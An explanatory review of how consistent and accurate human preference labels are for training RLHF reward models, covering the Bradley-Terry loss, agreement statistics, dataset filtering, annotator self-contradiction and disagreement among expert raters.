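# Reliability of human preference labels as a training signal for reward models

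## From human comparisons to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of their outputs. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer writes a reward function, a rule that gives each action a number, and the system learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. For many tasks, nobody knows how to write that rule. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give the example of a robot that helps people around the house, and the same problem applies to a chatbot that should give clear and tactful answers. In RLHF, people instead compare outputs, and a second model is trained to predict which one they will choose. Its prediction serves as the reward. Errors in the comparisons can pass through the second model into the finished system, so the reliability of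 the original judgements matters.

Two research groups independently proposed learning from preferences between behaviours in 2011. The modern form dates from *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), which used it to train simulated robots and Atari players. Contractors compared pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, and took three to five seconds on average to answer. About an hour of this feedback was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, which had no ready-made reward function. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) applied the method to OpenAI's language model GPT-3 to produce InstructGPT. Annotators preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original GPT-3, which had more than a hundred times as many parameters.

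### What an annotator records

Reward models are trained on preference labels, each of which records which of two outputs a human annotator judged better. In *Lecture 2* of an online course on RLHF, Lambert gives an example in which the prompt asks for one sentence on why the sky is blue. One output explains that molecules in the air scatter short blue wavelengths more than longer ones. The other trails off into "it's basically just physics". The annotator picks the first, and the pair and the annotator's choice together become one training example.

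For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues hired about 40 contractors who had done well on a screening test. To save time, they showed each contractor between four and nine outputs for a prompt and asked for a ranking. A ranking of four outputs contains six pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36, so the dataset has far more comparisons than its 33,000 training prompts. The method is appealing in large part because people find it much easier to say which of two answers is better than to write a good one.

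Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of a textbook on the method, that a preference label only marks an answer as better than the alternatives shown, and all of the answers may be wrong, including the chosen one. Training also usually discards how strongly the annotator preferred that answer. In Anthropic's early work, annotators marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the reward model was trained only on which answer they preferred.

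The label also depends on how the annotator understands the task. The InstructGPT contractors had to guess what a user wanted from the prompt. They put helpfulness to the user first during training, but the researchers asked them to put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluation. The same pair of answers could get opposite labels under the two sets of instructions without anyone making a mistake. Ouyang and colleagues openly describe their target as the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their annotators and themselves.

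### Fitting the reward model

A reward model is a model that learns from preference labels to give any output a single score. In the usual construction, engineers take a language model and replace its last layer with one that produces one number. They then need a rule that connects scores to choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. If outputs A and B have scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the probability that an annotator prefers A is

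$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r_A}}{e^{r_A}+e^{r_B}} = \sigma(r_A - r_B), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The function $\sigma$ is the sigmoid, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1. The prediction depends only on the gap between two scores, just as the gap between two chess players' Elo ratings gives the chance that one beats the other. Adding 100 to every score would change no prediction, so a score is meaningful only relative to other scores.

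Training adjusts the reward model until the labels in the dataset become as probable as possible. In practice that means minimising, over all the labelled pairs, the average of

$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma(r_{\text{preferred}} - r_{\text{rejected}}).$$

Suppose the model currently scores A above B. The loss is small if the annotator also chose A and large if the annotator chose B:

| Score gap, A over B | Predicted preference for A | Loss if the annotator chose A | Loss if the annotator chose B |
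|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.31 | 1.31 |
| 2 | 88% | 0.13 | 2.13 |
| 3 | 95% | 0.05 | 3.05 |

A confident prediction that turns out wrong adds a large loss, and each contrary label pulls the two scores closer together. If many annotators labelled this one pair and 73% of them chose A, the loss would be lowest at a gap of about 1. The gap therefore measures how predictably people choose A, not how much better A is. A trivial improvement that every annotator notices can produce a wider gap than an important one that half of them miss.

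The formula also makes the strong assumption that each output has one score on one scale. If people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, no set of scores can reproduce all three choices. In *Lecture 8* of the same course, Lambert argues that real preferences don't fit a single scale because they drift over time, change with the framing of the question, and mix many qualities that one number cannot separate. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) argue in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* that annotators often judge an output by where they expect it to lead and by what the system could have done instead, so a label expresses something closer to regret than to reward. Their training method, which is based on this view, improved results on mathematical reasoning benchmarks and human preference datasets. Bradley-Terry is still the standard, mostly because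 it is simple and has worked well enough.

The plain formula implies that annotators almost never err when the gap between scores is wide, yet people misclick and lose attention on easy items too. Christiano and colleagues had already adjusted for this by assuming a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random, which caps the predicted preference at 95% however far apart the scores are. This adjustment accounts for random label error, meaning mistakes that are independent across annotators and items, but not for mistakes that tend in the same direction.

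### Optimising the policy

The policy is the model that produces the outputs. It usually begins as a language model that has already learned to imitate good answers written by people. In the last stage, it writes outputs to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Annotators take no part in this stage. Ouyang and colleagues used 31,000 prompts with no human labels, so the policy's only feedback was the reward model's scores, which reflected anything the reward model had learned from the earlier comparisons, including errors. The score is a proxy reward, a learned number that training maximises in place of what people want.

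Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write the standard objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(y \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\right),$$

where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ an output, $\pi$ the policy under training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the model it started from. The first term is the expected reward. The second is a penalty on the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's distribution of outputs has moved from its starting point: one takes the logarithm of how much more likely an output has become and averages it over the outputs that the policy now writes. The penalty keeps the policy near the kind of text on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

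The constant $\beta$ controls how heavily the objective penalises the policy for moving away from the original model. The best policy under this objective multiplies each output's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to sum to one. If two outputs were equally likely at the start and their scores differ by 1, then with $\beta = 1$ the policy favours the higher-scoring one by 73 to 27, the same split as predicted for annotators' choices. With $\beta = 0.1$ the odds become about 22,000 to 1. At this setting, a mild majority among annotators becomes near certainty in the policy, so if the majority was mistaken, the policy chooses the worse of the two outputs nearly every time. Training that continues past the point where a higher proxy reward still means better outputs is known as over-optimisation.

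Rafailov and colleagues introduced direct preference optimisation, which skips the separate reward model. It expresses each output's reward as $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, so the Bradley-Terry loss trains the policy directly on the labels, and the labels matter just as much as they do when training a reward model.

### Consistency and accuracy

"Reliable" labels can mean labels that are consistent or labels that are accurate. Consistency is whether the same judgement comes back when an item is judged again. Researchers measure it across people as inter-annotator agreement, and within one person as self-consistency, by showing an annotator the same or an equivalent item again. Label accuracy is how often the preferred output is the better one by a standard independent of the annotator.

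Suppose a user asks how many days February had in 1900. One output answers 29, because 1900 is divisible by four. The other correctly answers 28, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. Five annotators who remember only the four-year rule all pick the first output, and pick it again when the item returns a month later. Their agreement and self-consistency are perfect, but their accuracy is zero. A reward model fitted to these labels would score the wrong answer higher, and labels from 500 more annotators who remember only that rule would strengthen that preference. This is systematic label error, in which the mistake comes from something the annotators share, so extra labels do not remove it.

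Majority voting can reduce random error. If five annotators each have a 70% chance of being right and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right about 84% of the time, and adding more such annotators raises that figure further. Low consistency is still a warning sign, because if an annotator gives opposite answers to the same factual question, one answer must be wrong. High consistency is much weaker evidence of accuracy, since an annotator can repeat the same mistake.

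Reward models are usually tested on how often they predict annotators' choices, which doesn't show whether those choices are correct. Ouyang and colleagues divided their annotators into five groups, trained reward models on four groups at a time and tested them on the fifth. The models predicted the unseen annotators' choices 69.6% of the time, compared with 72.4% for annotators whose labels they had trained on. This is good evidence that the models had learned more than individual annotators' quirks, but the percentages could be just as high if all the groups shared a misconception.

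For some tasks, an independent standard is hard to define. There is no answer key for deciding which of two short poems about a goldfish is better, so the useful question is whose taste the labels represent. Other tasks have measurable consequences. Outcome-grounded feedback is a reward that a program computes from what happened after a decision, in the world or in a simulator. The Decoder's *The next leap in AI depends on agents that learn by doing* describes a proposal by the reinforcement-learning researchers David Silver and Richard Sutton, whose examples of such feedback include a person's resting heart rate and a student's test results.

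### Where human labels stand in 2026

When RLHF for chatbots began, human labels were the only dependable source of feedback. Developers now also use automatic checks and labels written by other AI models. For mathematics and programming, they often use verifiable rewards, where a program compares the final answer with a known solution or runs the code against tests. These rewards have driven much of the progress on reasoning, but as Kim and colleagues note, many realistic language tasks have no dependable checker, and for those developers rely on human feedback. Rubrics can provide a reward for some of these tasks. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) describes how a rubric splits the quality of an answer into explicit criteria, which a language model judges one by one. The reward can be no more accurate than that model's judgments.

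AI-written preference labels copy the human comparison step most closely. The best-known example is Anthropic's Constitutional AI, in which a model compares outputs against a list of written principles. In its first version, AI labels covered harmlessness while people still labelled helpfulness (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*). Price explains much of the later use of AI labels. Lambert, in *Lecture 7*, puts a human preference label at between $1 and $10 or more, and an AI label at less than a cent, so 100,000 labels would cost at least $100,000 and possibly over $1 million from people, but under $1,000 from an AI.

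Lambert also reports a rule of thumb from practitioners that human data is "high-noise, low-bias" and AI-written data is the reverse. Calling human data low-bias seems too generous, because the textbook chapter itself lists biases that annotators share, including preferences for long answers, answers that agree with the user's stated beliefs, and answers that open well. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) points out that an AI judge that models human raters can inherit their biases.

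Nobody outside the leading AI companies knows what proportion of their preference labels comes from people rather than AI. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) finds that most providers still depend heavily on RLHF and disclose little about it. Lambert says that AI feedback has become the default, but also that the leading laboratories guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Both accounts can be true, because the same pipeline can use labels from either source, and some later studies got the best results by sending the hard comparisons to people and the rest to a model.

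Very little human preference data is public. According to Lambert, as of 2026 no open model comes with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. The largest recent releases are NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets. Money is one obstacle, since even a small contract with a labelling company costs around $500,000 and the buyer may throw out much of the early batches. Default contract terms also often forbid the buyer to publish the data. The instructions to annotators normally stay private too. OpenAI released its instructions for InstructGPT but then deleted them, and Lambert had to recover a copy. Without the labels and the instructions, outsiders cannot check whether a commercial model's behaviour reflects what its annotators preferred, or whether the annotators followed their instructions.

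## How consistently annotators judge

The annotators who labelled InstructGPT's training data agreed with one another 72.6% of the time. A second group, hired without the screening test, agreed 77.3% of the time. Two people guessing at random would agree on half of all comparisons, so 73% is well above chance but far from consensus. Estimating the number of wrong labels from this rate requires further assumptions, and the estimate varies a lot depending on which ones are made.

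### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. Cohen's kappa corrects it for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}.$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both annotators assigned labels at random, using each label as often as they actually do. If annotators choose the first and second output equally often, $p_e$ is 0.5, and 73% raw agreement gives a kappa of 0.46. The correction matters more when one label is much more common than the others. Two annotators who each call 90% of outputs harmless would agree 82% of the time by chance, so 91% raw agreement gives a kappa of only 0.5. On ordered scales, researchers often use a quadratic-weighted kappa, which weights each disagreement by the squared distance between the labels, so a disagreement of four points counts sixteen times as much as a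 disagreement of one.

Kappa compares two annotators at a time, while Krippendorff's alpha handles any number of them, even when each has labelled only some of the items. Alpha equals $1 - D_o/D_e$, where $D_o$ is the observed disagreement and $D_e$ is the disagreement expected from randomly shuffling all the labels among the items. The analyst chooses how to measure the difference between two labels, so the same formula works for categories, rankings and numerical scores.

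The intraclass correlation (ICC) is for numerical ratings. It is the share of the total variance that comes from real differences between items:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \sigma^2_{\text{rater}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}.$$

The rater term accounts for raters who score everything higher or lower than their colleagues. *Looking at the Driver/Rider in Autonomous Vehicles to Predict Take-Over Readiness* (2018) used the ICC to check human ratings, and adjusting for these differences raised the single-rater ICC considerably. The paper follows a common convention in which an ICC below 0.5 is poor, 0.5 to 0.75 is moderate, 0.75 to 0.9 is good, and above 0.9 is excellent.

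The same ratings can look more or less consistent depending on the statistic used. *Instrument-Anchored LLM Judges Transfer Expert Counseling-Quality Ratings Across Three German Corpora* (2026) reports several statistics for 24 counselling sessions, each rated by the same four experts. Two experts gave exactly the same score 47% of the time and came within one point 97% of the time. Alpha was 0.52, and the ICC was 0.53 for one rater and 0.82 for the average of all four. In a smaller set of six sessions from another collection, raters came within one point 94% of the time, yet alpha was only 0.24. Those six sessions were close in quality, so there was little real variation for the raters to agree about. Comparing kappas or alphas across datasets is risky for the same reason.

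### From agreement to error

Suppose that every comparison has a right answer, that each annotator gets it wrong with probability $e$, and that all errors are independent. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

$$(1-e)^2 + e^2 = 0.73,$$

which gives $e \approx 0.16$. About one label in six is wrong. A majority vote of three annotators errs only when at least two of them do, which happens with probability $3e^2(1-e) + e^3$, or about 7%. With five annotators it falls to about 3%.

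This is the optimistic reading. If annotators are equally skilled and every comparison has a right answer, 16% is the lowest error rate that fits 73% agreement. The table gives three situations that all produce the same 73%:

| Situation | One annotator wrong | Majority of three wrong | Majority of a huge panel wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair is equally hard and errors are independent | 16% | 7% | about 0% |
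| Everyone makes the same mistake on 10% of pairs, with independent errors on the rest | 27% | 18% | 10% |
| 46% of pairs are obvious to everyone, and everyone guesses on the rest | 27% | 27% | 27% |

In the second row, majority voting doesn't remove the 10% systematic label error, however many annotators vote. In the third row the errors are independent, but voting still doesn't help, because each annotator is equally likely to choose either label and so the majority is too.

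Annotators may also disagree without any label being wrong. If 84% of people prefer one poem and 16% prefer the other, two people chosen at random agree 73% of the time. A majority vote would then hide the minority's taste.

### What averaging buys

For numerical ratings, the Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average. If one rater has reliability $R_1$, the average of $k$ comparable raters has

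$$R_k = \frac{kR_1}{1 + (k-1)R_1}.$$

Broukhim, Weibel and Jolly (2026), in *Same Words, Different Judgments*, measured how consistently people judge AI responses. They took 100 prompts with two AI responses each from PRISM, a public dataset of conversations between people and language models. Some participants read the responses and others heard a synthetic voice speak them. After exclusions, 94 participants remained, and each response had about nine ratings per format, on a scale from 1 to 100.

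For audio, the average of 9.2 raters had an ICC of 0.806. The Spearman-Brown formula converts this to 0.31 for a single rater, which matches the direct estimate of 0.312. Text was somewhat lower, at 0.241 for one rater and 0.738 for an average of 8.9, though the difference between formats was not statistically significant. Nine raters are therefore enough to reach 0.80 for audio, but text would need about 13. Returns diminish quickly as raters are added. An ICC of 0.5 takes only three raters for audio and four for text, while 0.9 would take about 20 and 29.

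The ICC can be high even when raters share a bias. If every rater gives longer answers a few extra points, the ICC formula counts those points as a real difference between items. Readers in this experiment favoured longer responses, and listeners did so less strongly. Both groups also gave slightly higher scores to whichever response came second. Reversing the order for half the participants keeps this order effect from favouring one response overall, but it makes individuals disagree more.

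Broukhim and colleagues also found evidence that disagreement is concentrated on certain prompts, as in the last row of the table. They sorted the prompts by how far apart an AI model rated the two responses. One human rating matched the full panel's choice on 76–78% of prompts where that gap was widest, but on only 49–52% where it was narrowest, which is no better than guessing. They suggest using the AI ratings to decide how many people to ask, with two for clear cases and three for the others. That saves money on the clear cases, but three people are far too few to settle a pair on which each is close to guessing.

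Even a reliable average may depend on whether people read or hear the responses. The readers' panel and the listeners' panel preferred the same response on 53 of the 100 prompts. The two responses had similar ratings on many prompts, and the panels agreed more often when the difference in ratings was large. Still, a developer who trains a voice assistant on labels collected for text can't assume that listeners would have the same preferences.

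### Agreement in preference datasets

Published agreement rates vary widely. Broukhim and colleagues list earlier figures of 73–77% for text summaries, 63% for Anthropic's data on helpful and harmless answers, and 60% for music. If annotators choose each of the two options equally often, the last two rates correspond to kappas of 0.26 and 0.20. For MultiPref, a collection of 10,000 pairs with four annotators each, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports a weighted kappa of 0.268 and finds that annotators' preferences diverged on about 39% of pairs.

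The much higher agreement reported for NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets comes mostly from filtering. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), annotators scored the helpfulness of single responses, and the weighted kappa was initially 0.465. The researchers collected up to five ratings for each response and kept the three that agreed most. Together with other quality checks, this raised kappa to 0.706.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) had three to five annotators compare each pair of responses on a scale from "much better" one way to "much better" the other, with no option for a tie. Agreement on the raw labels was a kappa of 0.489. Kappa rose to 0.843 after the researchers kept only the three closest labels for each pair and dropped the 10% of pairs where even those three were far apart. It reached 0.878 after they also dropped pairs whose average label rounded to zero, which made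 up 22% of the samples.

Keeping only the labels closest to each other produces agreement even where there was none. Suppose five annotators flip coins to choose between two outputs. At least three coins must land on the same side, so keeping the three labels that agree most gives perfect agreement on every pair. The effect is weaker on a scale with more points, but it still raises agreement. The 0.489 is therefore the better estimate of how consistently people judged, since the 0.878 measures agreement among the labels that were kept.

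*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) reports a kappa of 0.890 across 40,476 samples, which calls for the same caution. More than 6,400 annotators from 77 countries and regions took part, including specialists in science and programming. The researchers credit strict recruitment, quality control and filtering, and all three probably helped. But they calculated the figure after keeping the three closest labels and removing pairs with wide disagreement, so it can't be compared with InstructGPT's 73%. Filtering may well remove careless labels, but it also removes pairs on which careful people disagree, and the final kappa doesn't show how much of each was removed.

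### Whether annotators agree with themselves

A difference in taste may explain why two people disagree, but it is a less convincing explanation when one person gives the same answer two very different scores. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, looked for such conflicts in two existing datasets. Their argument starts from survey research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found in 1964 that many people asked the same policy question months apart gave nearly random answers, which suggested that they had no settled opinion to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that AI researchers put great effort into combining preferences without first checking that the labels reflect preferences at all.

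Their first dataset came from *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, for which Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries. These participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. Up to four models answered each opening prompt, and the participant scored every answer from 1 to 100. The second dataset came from *PluriHarms*, for which Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) deliberately chose many borderline cases and asked 100 people to rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100.

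Ghafouri and colleagues turned each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and paired prompts whose embeddings had a similarity of at least 0.9 in PRISM or 0.7 in PluriHarms, where 1 is the maximum. They counted a pair as conflicting if the same annotator's two scores differed by at least 15 points. For the median annotator, 56.4% of similar pairs conflicted in PRISM and 36.7% in PluriHarms.

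The PRISM percentage is weak evidence that annotators contradict themselves, because similar prompts are not identical. It comes from a pool of about 44,000 pairs, which most likely includes different models' answers to the same prompt. Someone who scores a good answer 90 and a bad one 40 has not contradicted themselves. The researchers' closer analysis started from only 136 conflicts. Of these, only 65 involved the same response to the same prompt, and 44 of those 65 also came from the same model.

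Those 44 cases avoid the objection. The annotator's scores for the same text differed by 35 points on average and by as much as 90. The researchers sorted the cases into four kinds:

| Kind of response | Meaning | Example from PRISM | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The annotator has no real opinion but answers anyway | A polite reply to "Hello" scored 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The annotator forms a view on the spot, depending on what comes to mind | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model scored 87 and 54 | 14 |
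| Measurement artifact | The score reflects confusion or inattention | A reply that only repeated the user's words scored 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine preference | The annotator has a real attitude, which may not be fully settled | A reply agreeing with a political statement scored 63 and 85 | 1 |

The researchers selected only conflicts, so this table would not include a fully stable preference, and the 44 cases can't show how often people contradict themselves. The four kinds call for different remedies. Ghafouri and colleagues would exclude or downweight non-attitudes, ask better questions where people construct preferences, fix the task where it confuses people, and train on genuine preferences.

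Sorting real cases this way takes guesswork, because nobody can observe that an opinion is missing. The researchers put all 18 conflicts over greetings and similar small talk in the first group, largely because they couldn't imagine anyone having a stable preference about such exchanges. A careless movement of the slider could produce the same scores, and so could a change in the other answers on the screen, if people score partly by comparison.

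In PluriHarms, no annotator rated the same prompt twice, and the similarity threshold left seven pairs of prompts. One researcher judged three of those pairs equivalent and decided which prompt was more harmful in the other four. By that researcher's standard, annotators in about 106 of the 240 conflicts had noticed a real difference and scored the more harmful prompt higher. For example, annotators on average scored a question about the personal details in a school's records 23 points above a question about how the school records grades.

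On the three equivalent pairs, which are a fairer test, annotators' two scores differed by more than 30 points in 16.7% of cases. The rate was only 5% for two harmless questions about executives at Goldman Sachs, but 24% for two requests to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems. One annotator scored the reactor requests 100 and 0. The average also fell from 80 to 65 between the two wordings, a shift that adding more annotators would not remove.

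For two questions about reverse-engineering an app, 22% of annotators gave scores more than 30 points apart, but the averages were almost the same because the individual differences cancelled out. It is debatable whether the questions are equivalent, since only one includes an assurance that the researcher won't exploit the weaknesses, and Ghafouri and colleagues treated a similar assurance in another pair as a real difference.

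Researchers who analysed harm scores for the PluriHarms prompts report that removing inconsistent annotators flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of prompts. They grouped the prompts by theme, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator, they divided the variance of scores within a theme by the variance expected from a random selection of that person's scores, and they counted annotators with a high ratio as inconsistent. They then repeatedly drew panels of five and classified each prompt by majority vote, with a harm score of 50 as the cut-off. The more consistent half of annotators gave harm scores 13.2 points higher on average, which suggests that inconsistency doesn't fully cancel out.

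The appendix shows a smaller effect than the headline figure of 18.6%. Compared with panels drawn from all annotators, panels drawn only from the consistent half changed the classification of 17 of the 150 prompts, and panels drawn only from the inconsistent half changed 11. The 18.6% appears to be the sum of the two. Removing inconsistent annotators alone changed about 11% of classifications, and borderline prompts change classification easily in panels of five.

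The measure of inconsistency may also penalize careful judgment, because PluriHarms deliberately includes both mild and severe prompts, even within a theme. An annotator who rates a mild privacy question 10 and a severe one 90 can get a high ratio, while someone who reacts only to the topic gets a low one. The 13-point gap may partly reflect the difference between people who judge severity and people who judge topics. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing the supposedly inconsistent group would improve a reward model.

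Developers probably can't avoid inconsistent judgments by recruiting different people. Age, education, politics and the other traits that Ghafouri and colleagues tested barely predicted who would be inconsistent. Traits also explain little of the disagreement between people. Li and colleagues found that traits accounted for about 2% of the variation in harm scores, or 7% when the statistical model allowed traits to interact, while features of the prompts accounted for 27%.

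Showing annotators some items twice directly checks their consistency. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend repeating 5–8% of each person's items, with at least 20 other items between the two showings. At 50 cents a label, repeating 5% of a 10,000-label project would add $250 to a $5,000 budget. Repeats identify annotators who answer at random, but not one who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" when the developer also wanted emotional support.

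## Whether experts agree with one another

Hiring annotators who know the subject should make labels more consistent when people disagree because some of them lack knowledge, as with the leap-year question. It may not help when they all know the facts but want different things from an answer.

An early study compared annotators by training rather than professional expertise. In *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024) gave 209 pairs of responses to well-educated in-house annotators with several rounds of training and to annotators hired from the general public. Each group could prefer either response or call a tie. The groups gave the same verdict on 70% of pairs and opposite verdicts on 4.5%. On the rest, one group preferred a response and the other called a tie. Yan and colleagues used the trained group as the standard for judging both the public and AI annotators, but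 they didn't measure how well the trained annotators agreed with one another.

### Three psychiatrists, 360 responses

The clearest evidence against relying on expertise comes from mental health. Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, asked three certified psychiatrists to rate 360 AI responses to invented messages about mental health problems. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered 90 messages, which varied in clinical severity and in how openly the writer described the symptoms. The psychiatrists first spent 90 minutes going through the rubric together and comparing practice ratings. They then worked alone, without knowing which model had written what, and scored every response from 1 to 5 on eight factors:

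| Factor | ICC, one rater | ICC, average of three | Alpha |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 0.087 | 0.223 | −0.203 |
| Likelihood of harm | 0.161 | 0.366 | −0.014 |
| Severity of harm | 0.186 | 0.406 | −0.001 |
| Correctness | 0.204 | 0.434 | 0.067 |
| Empathy and validation | 0.204 | 0.435 | −0.024 |
| Relevance | 0.256 | 0.507 | 0.062 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 0.274 | 0.532 | 0.131 |
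| Active listening | 0.295 | 0.556 | 0.209 |

Jafari and colleagues count an ICC below 0.40 as poor, and the ICC for a single psychiatrist's ratings was below that on every factor. The ICC for lay readers in Broukhim and colleagues' experiment was 0.24, so the psychiatrists were no more consistent than members of the public rating ordinary chatbot answers. The comparison is rough because the responses the psychiatrists rated probably differed little in quality, which lowers the ICC. The three psychiatrists' overall averages were 4.19, 3.76 and 3.64, and a typical rating was about half a point from the panel's mean, which is enough to hide small differences between responses.

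The alpha of −0.203 for boundaries is below the zero expected from chance, but this may simply reflect fixed differences in how strict the raters were. In the detailed figures from Jafari and colleagues, Rater C gave a 2 to 332 of the 360 responses, while Rater A used 3, 4 and 5. The paper describes the negative alpha as some raters scoring high where others scored low. Fixed differences in strictness can push alpha below zero because two ratings of one response always come from different people, while some of the random pairs that alpha uses as its baseline come from the same person and so tend to be close. If each of three raters gave their own single score to every response, alpha would be −0.5.

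A fixed difference in strictness matters less for preference labels, because it cancels out when one person compares two responses. Rater C's boundary scores don't reverse Rater A's preferences. On about 85% of pairs, C would have given both responses a 2 and so had no preference.

Across all factors, expert A gave a higher score than expert C in 52% of cases and a lower score in 15%. Jafari and colleagues see C as consistently the strictest, partly because C gave the highest scores for severity and likelihood of harm (4.73 and 4.78). In the results, high harm scores mean more harm, but the methods section defines 5 as the best score on every factor. If the methods section is right, C thought the responses were safer than the other two experts did and was strict only about their quality.

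The experts disagreed more about the most dangerous topics, suicide and self-harm, than about ADHD. Their ratings differed from the panel's mean by an average of 0.598 points for responses that risked supporting suicidal ideation and 0.566 for self-harm, compared with 0.461 for responses that risked punishing ADHD-related behaviour. Jafari and colleagues describe suicide and self-harm as the most disputed topics, although the average was slightly higher, at 0.602, for responses that might reinforce hallucinations. The difference between suicide and ADHD is statistically significant but small, at about 0.14 points. Clinical guidance is more prescriptive about suicide than about ADHD, so a developer might have hoped for more agreement on suicide.

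In interviews after the rating, the psychiatrists described different ideas of a good response. Expert A asked first whether a response could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether the user would seek help, since a safe but cold reply might make them close the chat. Expert C wanted responses to take account of the user's culture and circumstances. On boundaries, C gave a high score only if the response explicitly reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, while A was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

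Jafari and colleagues doubt that further discussion would settle such differences, because one expert would have to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. They seem right that the experts wouldn't agree on which rule to use, but too pessimistic about the ratings. Both rules for boundaries are easy to check, so if the researchers had written either one into the rubric, the psychiatrists could probably have applied it consistently, even while disagreeing about whether it was the right rule. Other disagreements are harder to settle with a written rule. The experts saw a single reply and none of what followed, and each had to imagine who was reading it. Expert B also pointed out that there is no objective test for a good response.

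With only three raters, the experiment can show that qualified people sometimes disagree badly, but not how often they do. Only one rater represents each outlook, and all three trained in the United States. Nobody rated a response twice, so some of the disagreement between psychiatrists may come from individual psychiatrists rating inconsistently. The interviews came last, and people can describe principles that make their earlier choices look more consistent than they were. The explanation is most convincing for boundaries, where C's stated rule predicts the nearly constant score.

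### Experts who agree

Therapists judging similar material have agreed much more often. In *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs' Psycho-Counseling Skills* (Zhang, Eack and Chen, 2025), two professional psychotherapists compared 200 pairs of replies to people seeking counselling and preferred the same reply in 174 pairs, or 87%. That gives a kappa of about 0.74 if each therapist chose the first reply in half the pairs.

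However, these pairs were easy to judge. For each client's message, the researchers had four models write replies and asked GPT-4o to score them on seven principles, such as empathy and support for the client's autonomy. They kept only pairs whose average scores differed by at least one point on a five-point scale. Broukhim and colleagues' lay raters were also most reliable on pairs that an AI model scored far apart. The 87% is good evidence that therapists can recognise a clearly better reply, but we can infer little from it about how they judge replies closer in quality.

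Financial experts have also agreed closely, at least on narrow questions. Zhou, He and colleagues (2026), in *AgenticFinBench*, collected 230 real requests to financial AI agents, ranging from simple facts about funds to full company valuations. To check their automatic scoring, they had senior financial experts judge samples of the agents' work. Two experts judged each item independently, without knowing which system had produced it:

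| What the experts judged | Items | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent's own records supported a claim | 2,126 | 93% | 0.86 |
| Whether the evidence confirmed or refuted a claim | 1,372 | 90% | 0.81 |
| Whether an answer met a requirement in the rubric | 1,827 | 86% | 0.73 |
| Whether an answer made an error listed in the rubric | 1,128 | 85% | 0.71 |
| Which of two whole answers was better, ties allowed | – | 71% | – |

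The last row is the closest to a preference label, and it has the lowest agreement. With three possible verdicts, 71% agreement corresponds to a kappa of about 0.57 if the experts used all three equally often, or 0.42 if they almost never called a tie. One answer may have had better facts and the other a better argument, so the experts had to decide how much each mattered. Many pairs were probably also close in quality, since 13 of the 18 systems tested had average scores between 83 and 89 out of 100.

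### Why agreement varies so much

The label format explains only part of the difference in expert agreement. Therapists and financial experts both compared pairs of answers, but the agreement rates within the two groups differed by 16 percentage points. Comparing two answers removes the effect of some experts being stricter than others, but it doesn't make it easier to choose between answers of similar quality.

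Expert agreement depends heavily on how difficult the items are. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compares texts that several language models labelled alike with texts on which the models disagreed. Subject experts agreed with one another 93% of the time on the first group and 60% on the second, and agreement among other human coders fell similarly. A benchmark of mostly easy items can therefore make any panel look reliable.

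Agreement also depends on the quality being judged, even within one subject. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 emotional-support replies on three qualities. Kappa was 0.80 for how far a reply soothed the user and 0.69 for reframing, but only 0.40 for endorsement. The endorsement estimate is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.64. The other two suggest that experts can agree on at least some judgments about mental health.

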